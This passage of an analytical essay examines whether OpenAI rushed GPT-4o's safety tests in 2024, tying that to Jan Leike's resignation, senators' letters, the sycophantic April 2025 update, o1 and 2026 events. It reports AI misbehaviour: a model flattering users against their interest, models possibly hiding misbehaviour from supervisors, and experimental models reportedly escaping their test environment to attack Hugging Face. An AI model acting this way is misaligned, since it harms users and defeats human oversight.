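For hacking and autonomy, GPT-4o was so far below the "high" rating that testing almost any late version would probably have led to the same decision. METR also found no significant increase over GPT-4, which supports this view. The margin is harder to estimate for biology, where OpenAI published little about its thresholds, and for persuasion, where its later tests gave different results from the first ones. If more time in May would have changed anything, it would most likely have been the result for biology or persuasion.

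### Harms the tests were not designed to find

The four categories covered neither flattery nor long conversations with suicidal users. The closest test in the system card checked whether the model gives instructions for self-harm, and OpenAI reported a perfect score. A model could pass that test and still deepen someone's despair. OpenAI had also noticed early testers talking to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it; one said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared benign and that it would study emotional reliance further.

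The deaths and other harms alleged in the later lawsuits therefore don't by themselves show that the week's tests produced a wrong result. They may show instead that OpenAI tested for too few kinds of harm.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is better evidence of that. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

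OpenAI explains how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had begun to use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI had not yet brought its research on emotional reliance into the release process. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

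OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had not made the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus. It said such use had been less common a year earlier.

The testers had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI set aside the impressions of the people who came closest to noticing it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the testers ran out of time. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch.

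## Whether a rushed test shows that products came first

Jan Leike explained his resignation in a thread on X on 17 May 2024, four days after the GPT-4o launch and eight weeks before the Post's report. He wrote that he and OpenAI's leaders had long disagreed about the company's "core priorities" and had finally reached a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted the thread that day. The drift from safety toward products that he described had gone on "over the past years".

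His most concrete complaint was that his team had at times struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He said the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. When OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company then had. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities* compared his complaint with that promise and concluded that OpenAI had apparently not kept it.

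Leike did not mention GPT-4o or its tests, but he may have had them in mind. He said that safety "processes" had suffered, which could include the tests, and he was still at the company during the test week, since his last day was 16 May. He was complaining about years of decisions, though, so that week was at most the latest example.

### How OpenAI replied

Altman first answered with a short post, agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and promising that it would. Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* quoted the post. That Saturday, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a joint note, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces the note in full.

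Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of advanced AI, worked hard to release GPT-4 safely and adopted the Preparedness Framework. They expected future systems to act on users' behalf and to need far more safety work. They weren't sure when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releasing such systems, but wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

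They didn't mention computing power, so they neither accepted nor denied Leike's most concrete complaint. Their remark about timelines fits poorly with the launch five days earlier, whose date had not moved. They were writing about more capable models still to come, so the remark doesn't quite contradict that launch, but it does provide a standard for judging OpenAI's later releases.

### How the test week became evidence for Leike

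Critics were faulting OpenAI's priorities before anyone had reported on the test week. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), law professor Peter Salib based his argument on the resignations alone. He reasoned that people who feared dangerous AI would find few better places to work on safety than the leading lab, so they would leave only if the lab had stopped supporting that work. He considered whether the safety research had become obsolete, but rejected this because Leike and Ilya Sutskever could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

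This is good evidence that Leike meant what he said, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives, because a company can value safety research and still lose people over how much to spend on it. Sutskever's departure also gives the argument little support. He had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, which gave him another reason to leave, and he said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AI "that is both safe and beneficial".

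In the text that the Sun Journal reprinted, the Post went from employees' dismay over the tests to Leike's resignation with the word "Meanwhile", then quoted William Saunders's remark about "rushed and not very solid" safety work. The reporters did not say that either man was talking about GPT-4o, and Saunders had left OpenAI before the model's test week.

Saunders had not been one of the testers either. According to Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024), he spent his three years at OpenAI on the team that became Superalignment, so he had seen the company from much the same position as Leike. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reports that on another podcast he compared OpenAI to the builders of the Titanic and accused it of "prioritizing getting out newer, shinier products". His wording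 is so close to Leike's that it is hard to count the remark as a separate observation. Saunders accepted that no new technology is free of risk, and said he wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps".

Within days, Brian Schatz and four other senators sent Altman a letter, dated 22 July, that cited the Post's article among several news reports and asked twelve questions (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked about the promised computing power, agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company, and whether outside experts could test models before release. They did not ask about the test week. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, nevertheless praised them for responding to claims that OpenAI had "haphazardly rushed safety tests", and used the episode to call for legislation. The Decoder's report on the letter also mentioned Leike's criticism alongside the rushed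 tests.

Senator Chuck Grassley misreported part of the Post's story in a letter dated 1 August (Grassley, 2024). He wrote that the Post had quoted multiple employees admitting that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" safety protocols. Both words came from one person, the Preparedness representative, who conceded that the timing was squeezed but said of the tests, "I definitely don't think we skirted".

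Warren and Trahan (2024) went furthest in connecting the two stories. In their letter of 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote that an executive had resigned "in the wake of the release of GPT-4o", then quoted Leike and Saunders in turn. A reader would naturally assume both men were describing that launch. But the lawmakers' questions were more specific than those in the earlier letters. They asked whether OpenAI had changed its safety review after GPT-4o's "compressed safety timeline", and requested a flowchart showing who could veto a release.

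### From a fixed date to a ranking

The critics' inference has four steps:

1. OpenAI's leaders fixed a launch date before the testers had a finished model.
2. Safety staff wanted more time.
3. The date held.
4. So OpenAI ranked the product above safety.

The Preparedness representative's account supports the first step, since he was already worried about the timing in April. The evidence for the second step comes mainly from anonymous sources, though both the Post and Fortune had such sources. Nobody disputes the third step.

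The fourth follows only if the leaders thought more time would make a real difference to safety. The value of a delay depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much harm the changed decision would prevent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the leaders saw a 1 in 100 chance that two more weeks would uncover a high rating, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that releasing such a model would cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The delay would then prevent $200,000 of expected harm, and a company could decline it without being callous. If they put the chances at 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the delay would prevent $200 million, and declining it looks much worse. People who cared equally about catastrophes could therefore make opposite choices, and keeping the release date doesn't show what OpenAI's leaders believed.

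The Post's report that staff expected GPT-4o to pass suggests the lower numbers. That expectation is not a reasonable defence of the decision, because OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework to replace such expectations with measurements. A company that shortens a test because it already expects the result is treating the test as a formality, which was roughly the dismayed employees' complaint.

The fallback plan is harder for the critics to explain. The leaders agreed to launch an older version if necessary, so "products came first" describes their priorities poorly. On paper, at least, they put safety ahead of having the newest model, but they put the launch date ahead of giving the testers a comfortable amount of time.

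OpenAI could also have run a new procedure badly the first time. Mira Murati had delayed earlier launches when the safety teams asked, which somewhat supports this reading because it makes her refusal in May look like an exception. But she could equally have refused because competition with Google had become harder to resist. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at the launches that followed.

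### Testing a model and learning to control one

Even if OpenAI clearly rushed the testing in May, we could infer little directly about Leike's own work. His Superalignment team was looking for ways to control systems that did not yet exist, while the Preparedness team spent days or weeks measuring what a finished model could do so that OpenAI could decide whether to release it.

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), given to a Senate subcommittee that September, explains the second problem. Developers train today's models by having people reward them when they appear to do the right thing. This method stops working if a model can manipulate its supervisors or hide its misbehaviour until after release. OpenAI could not learn how to solve this from hacking or biology tests, and generous funding for the Superalignment team would not have given the GPT-4o testers more time.

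Testing before a launch also competes with products for time, while long-term research competes with them for computing power and people over years. A company could therefore support one well and neglect the other. The Preparedness representative said his team had the full support of top executives, in the same spring that Leike's team was struggling for computing power, and both men may have been right. Saunders also treated the two separately, telling the senators that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous abilities and that Superalignment's leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources.

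The same executives made the decisions about testing GPT-4o and the decisions Leike described, under the same commercial pressure. The rushed testing therefore makes his account somewhat more believable, but records of how OpenAI allocated its computing power would be far better evidence.

That was the five senators' first question. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that it would continue to uphold the 20% promise over multiple years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. He added that the promise had always covered safety efforts across the company. OpenAI's original announcement partly supports him, since it said that many teams would contribute. But it had set the computing power aside for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety in general. It also allowed four years,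 so OpenAI could have given Leike's team too little computing power in the first year without strictly breaking its promise. Kwon gave no figure for what the team received.

Kahn and colleagues found other signs of the cultural change Leike described. Nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned in the six months to October 2024. The company grew from fewer than 800 employees to almost 1,800 in under a year, and many of the new staff worked in product management, sales and other commercial jobs. One source heard fewer conversations about research and more about products. Some remaining employees were glad to lose colleagues they considered too worried about safety to release anything. Any company with a suddenly popular product would hire salespeople, so the growth alone is weak evidence of a cultural change. A popular product is a less likely explanation for the loss of so many safety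 researchers.

### Whether it was a single lapse

Problems with safety reviews predated GPT-4o. Warren and Trahan cited a New York Times report that Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then admitted it. Because Microsoft ran the trial, it is weaker evidence about OpenAI than about how much a safety board could control once a business partner had the model.

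Murati testified in May 2026 that she did not believe Altman was telling the truth when he told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Harrison Dupré does not name the model or say whether it skipped the review. But Murati also took questions about the period before Altman's firing in November 2023, half a year before GPT-4o came out, so she may well have been describing an earlier model. If so, her testimony lends some support to Leike's claim that the trouble went back years.

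The launch of o1 in September 2024 was an early test of OpenAI's promise to do better. The model worked through problems step by step and was stronger at mathematics and logic than its predecessors. Kahn and colleagues reported that many of the teams under Murati thought it wasn't ready, and that some staff considered it too inconsistent and not safe enough. According to their source, Altman pushed for a quick release, largely to impress investors in a funding round that would value OpenAI at $150 billion. Weeks after the launch, the team that normally refines a model's helpfulness and safety before its release was still working on o1.

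OpenAI responded through Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, both members of the board's safety committee. They said the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. Their statement is some evidence of that because they were responsible for overseeing safety, but this also means they were partly judging their own work. The complaints also mixed safety with ordinary worries about quality, and OpenAI had released only a preview and a smaller version of o1.

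Still, it was becoming harder to excuse rushed testing on the grounds that a model was low-risk. Saunders told the Senate that o1 was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI rated this risk medium under its framework, so it could release the model, but there were now more dangerous capabilities that a rushed test could miss.

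In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testing time had fallen from months to days, according to *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (Jikguard, 2025). OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests, so they needed less time. Johannes Heidecke, speaking for the company, said it had struck a good balance.

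Automation can justify shorter testing when a computer can run and mark the tests. It does much less to justify shorter studies of whether novices learn something dangerous, or less time for discoveries that depend on people using a model at length. Windows Central reported that, according to one of the paper's sources, testers of GPT-4 had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. A test lasting a few days could easily miss such capabilities. The report also weakens the case that the testing of GPT-4o was a one-time failure, because testers were again saying they had too little time less than a year after OpenAI promised more of it before major launches.

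OpenAI faced the same accusation in 2026. In July, its experimental models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some OpenAI staff reportedly blamed pressure to release new models. California sued the company in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack resulted from a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

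OpenAI's conduct between those two events is the best evidence on the other side. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Its reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early signs that a coming model called Astra might reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Safety monitoring also added roughly a fifth to the computing power used by the activity it covered. OpenAI did not announce that any release date had moved.

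Six weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also described a decision not to release it, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay and said that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

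In May 2024 safety staff asked for more time, but OpenAI kept the launch date. In 2026 researchers objected and OpenAI held the model back, which conflicts with the view that products always come first there. But the company's models had attacked another firm two months earlier, so a further accident would have hurt the business as well. The decision shows that OpenAI could put safety ahead of a launch in 2026, when the danger was already public. In 2024 its leaders had no such incident behind them, and a rival was holding an event the day after the launch.
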